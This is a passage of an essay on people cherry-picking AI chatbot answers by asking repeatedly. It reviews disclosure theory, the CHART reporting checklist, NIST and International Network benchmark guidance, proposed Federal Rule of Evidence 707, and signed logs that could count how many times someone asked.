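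Disclosure stops early if readers can't tell whether a silent person has anything to hide. *Inference under Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) traces this point to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye, in which readers can't tell people who withhold bad evidence from people who have none. Suppose half of the users never kept a log, for innocent reasons. Users with logs still show them if they succeeded on the first or second try. Everyone else stays silent, and a "yes" without a log has a ratio of 0.94. If a user who needed five tries stays silent, a reader who started at 50% ends at 48%, whereas the log would have lowered that to 7%. This harms users who got a "yes" on the first try but can't prove it.

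*Inference under Selectively Disclosed Data* extends the problem to people who can show only part of their data. In its simplest example, each result is favourable with probability 90% if a claim is true and 80% if it is false. A sender is equally likely to have zero, one or two results and can hide any of them. The game has several equilibria, and in the one the paper considers most reasonable, senders show every favourable result and no unfavourable ones. A reader who starts out 50% confident in the claim rises to 56% after seeing two favourable results but falls to 49% after seeing one.

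A single favourable result makes the reader slightly less confident, because the sender may be hiding a second, unfavourable one. The reader's confidence should be 53% if the sender honestly has only one result and 36% if the sender is hiding a bad one, but the reader can't tell which is true and so settles on 49% in both cases. People who ask a model once and report the answer are in the honest sender's position, so they have a reason to want a rule or a tool that lets them prove they asked only once.

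A claim to have asked the model only once is also hard to prove. A log can show that certain answers exist, but it's much harder to show that no others do.

Experiments suggest that many people don't treat silence as bad news even when the theory's conditions hold. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player a secret number from 1 to 5, which the player could either show truthfully or withhold. The other player earned more for guessing it accurately, while the first earned more if the guess was high. Everyone knew that the first player had seen the number. The first players tended to withhold low numbers, as they would if they expected guessers to overestimate them. Many guessers did, because they weren't suspicious enough of silence. Repeated feedback helped, but someone reading chatbot answers online gets almost no such feedback.

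There is similar evidence from the film industry. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that films distributors withheld from critics before release earned more than comparable films that critics had seen, evidently because some filmgoers didn't consider why there were no reviews.

If readers are this trusting, people with poor records have even less reason to disclose them. That makes rules more important, and several now cover part of the problem.

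### Studies of health chatbots

The rule that requires the most disclosure is a checklist for studies that test chatbots on medical questions. In *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, the CHART Collaborative (2025) reviewed 137 such studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic facts such as the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. It then asked 531 people, including doctors, statisticians and journal editors, to rate possible requirements.

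Under the resulting checklist, researchers must provide their prompts, explain how they developed them, give the date and place of each query, and say whether each prompt had its own chat session. They must also explain how they determined the sample size, which is close to stating a stopping rule, and describe any test of whether the answers were reproducible. An accompanying diagram has blanks for the number of repeat queries and discrepancies. Most importantly, researchers must provide all the chatbot's output.

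CHART treats prompt development as a separate testing phase that researchers should describe, but it is unclear whether they should also report the answers from that phase. A researcher could therefore try 20 wordings, keep the one that made the chatbot look best, and publish every answer to that wording.

Six journals published CHART simultaneously in August 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*. Authors have to follow CHART only if their journal requires it, and the CHART Collaborative is still trying to persuade clinical journals to do so. The group planned to consider changes to the guideline every six months at first and to review that schedule by the end of 2026.

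### Benchmark evaluations

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models with automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. Guidance from other governments still cited the draft in July.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft treats the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers use five runs per task, and they argue that a single run can't show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks or fails unpredictably on different ones. A company can work around consistent failures by not giving the agent those tasks. The researchers also support the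 draft's suggestion that evaluators release transcripts, which the draft lists only as an "emerging practice".

*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, goes further on selection. In this document, written in July for outside evaluators, the network of nine countries and the European Union asks them to run several trials per question, record how many, and say whether the score is an average, a majority vote or pass@k. It also asks them to record every setting they tried and discarded, and to explain their final choice.

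The document calls tuning the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using two to five questions for early exploration, 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% only once, for the reported result. This is the same remedy as retesting a winner on new tasks. The score is noisier because it comes from fewer questions. With 100 of 500 questions held back for the final score, the standard error is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times as large as with all 500.

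The International Network tells evaluators to keep full logs but doesn't require them to publish any. Its guidance is also voluntary and excludes tests of agents, deliberate attempts to break safeguards, and measurements of how a model tends to behave. Alarming transcripts mostly come from those kinds of tests.

### Conferences and publishers

Rules for authors mostly require them to disclose whether they used AI, and seldom how many answers they generated. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, wants authors to disclose that they used AI tools and describe how. In its 2023 advice on citing ChatGPT, the American Psychological Association recommends keeping the exact text of an answer, because the same prompt will produce a different one in another session. But an author who follows that advice can still generate ten answers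 and cite the best without disclosing the other nine.

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, came closer with its 2025 paper checklist. It asked authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing than the reported experiments, for instance on failed or preliminary ones. The answer gives readers a rough idea of how much was left out, but not what the unreported experiments showed. Authors could also answer "no" to checklist items if they justified it.

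### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts came close to adopting a rule on AI evidence but backed away from it. Under the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which Bexis (2025) quotes, machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness would have to meet Rule 702's standards for experts. It would have to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient data, come from reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case.

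Proposed Rule 707 doesn't mention repeated queries. A judge could still have asked about them, since a draft note in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) warns that "a rate of error" may be hard to establish without an expert. The papers also discuss the Weber case, in which the expert couldn't recall his Copilot prompts. Rule 707 wouldn't have applied to him even in a federal court, because he testified in person and Rule 702 already covers such experts.

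That overlap became one of the main objections. The Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already dealt with AI evidence and that the proposed rule addressed speculative future needs, as Williams (2026) reports in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In June 2026 the committee that oversees all the federal rules sent the proposal back for revision and further study. The evidence committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs the rule at all, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario, by contrast, expected to have the text of its own draft rules in November, as Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to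 formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

Meanwhile, experts have to rely on professional advice. AICPA & CIMA's *Expert witness used Copilot to cross-check calculations, irking judge* (2025) recommends that forensic accountants who rely substantially on an AI answer disclose the platform, the prompt and the date. An expert who asked 20 times could disclose all three for the one query that agreed with them, without mentioning the other 19. The article adds that an expert who finds a source through AI and verifies it can cite the source alone, which is sound because the source is then the evidence.

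Even when an expert uses a model only to confirm a finished opinion, the confirmation is worth little unless the court knows how many times the expert asked. An expert who already has a conclusion knows which answer to hope for. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* describes a 2025 case, Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools, in which a court allowed an expert's testimony partly because he had written his report first and used a chatbot afterwards to double-check it. Nothing suggests that he asked more than once.

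### Letting software keep the count

Chat software can record how often a user regenerated an answer, so disclosure doesn't have to rely on the user's memory. It can store the conversation as a tree, with a new branch for each regenerated answer, and label the displayed answer "2/3" to show that it is the second of three. If a link to the shared conversation displays every branch, readers can see the discarded answers. If it displays only the chosen branch, readers can trust that the answer wasn't forged, but they can't tell whether the user selected it from several. Even a complete tree leaves out whatever the user tried in other chats.

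A signed log could cover every prompt and answer in an account. The provider would add a digital signature to each entry, which anyone could check but only the provider could produce. Each entry would also contain a short code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone deleted or changed an entry, the next entry's code would no longer match. The user could still remove entries from the end of the log, so the provider would also have to confirm how many there are.

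A provider's count of attempts can miss some because one person can have several accounts. Suppose the provider stamps an answer "1 of 1" if the account has asked that question only once. A user with ten accounts can ask once from each and, with the 70/30 model, has a 97% chance of getting at least one stamped "yes" to a false claim. A reader who trusts the stamp is then worse off than one who sees no stamp. No provider can count the attempts of people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

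Counting attempts is easier inside an agent, because the scaffold starts each one and can report the total automatically. The International Network wants evaluators to tag logs as debugging, development or final runs. Evaluators should set the tag before each run starts, because someone who can add it afterwards may be tempted to label a disappointing final run as debugging.

### Objections

Disclosure rules can be a burden, as people often complain. A single attempt at a hard mathematical conjecture can cost hundreds of dollars, and the International Network admits that it doesn't know which of its recommendations evaluators with little money should put first. But disclosing the number of draws doesn't require anyone to make more of them. Someone who asked once needs to write only one short sentence, and the work grows only with the number of attempts. It's reasonable to ask for more disclosure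 when more depends on the answer, so a lawyer who files a chatbot's output in court should keep better records than someone who posts a joke.

Confidentiality is harder to handle. Prompts can contain a patient's history, a company's plans or a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. In Tremblay, the final ruling protected the authors' unfavourable outputs because the prompts reflected lawyers' thinking. Disclosing counts alone, as in the music publishers' case, avoids much of this problem. If the wording changed between attempts, a neutral reviewer could read the prompts privately and publish a count for each wording.

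People can also game a count by redefining an attempt. An agent that writes 50 drafts in one long session could be reported as making one attempt or 50. Reporting the total computation used alongside the count makes this harder to hide. Readers can catch cruder dishonesty by repeating the query, provided the disclosure gives the exact prompt and version. If someone reports seven yeses in ten draws and a reader gets none in ten, a gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand if both had the same underlying rate of yeses. Repeating the query doesn't work if the provider has since changed or withdrawn the model.

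A company that discloses 200 attempts may lose customers to a rival that made 2,000 and didn't disclose them, which is a good reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure. A leaderboard, conference or court can remove this disadvantage by requiring the same disclosure from everyone at once.

In creative work, the goal is often to select the best output, and a poem is no worse for being the best of 50. But if a publisher offers the poem as proof of how well the model writes, readers need to know that it was chosen from 50.
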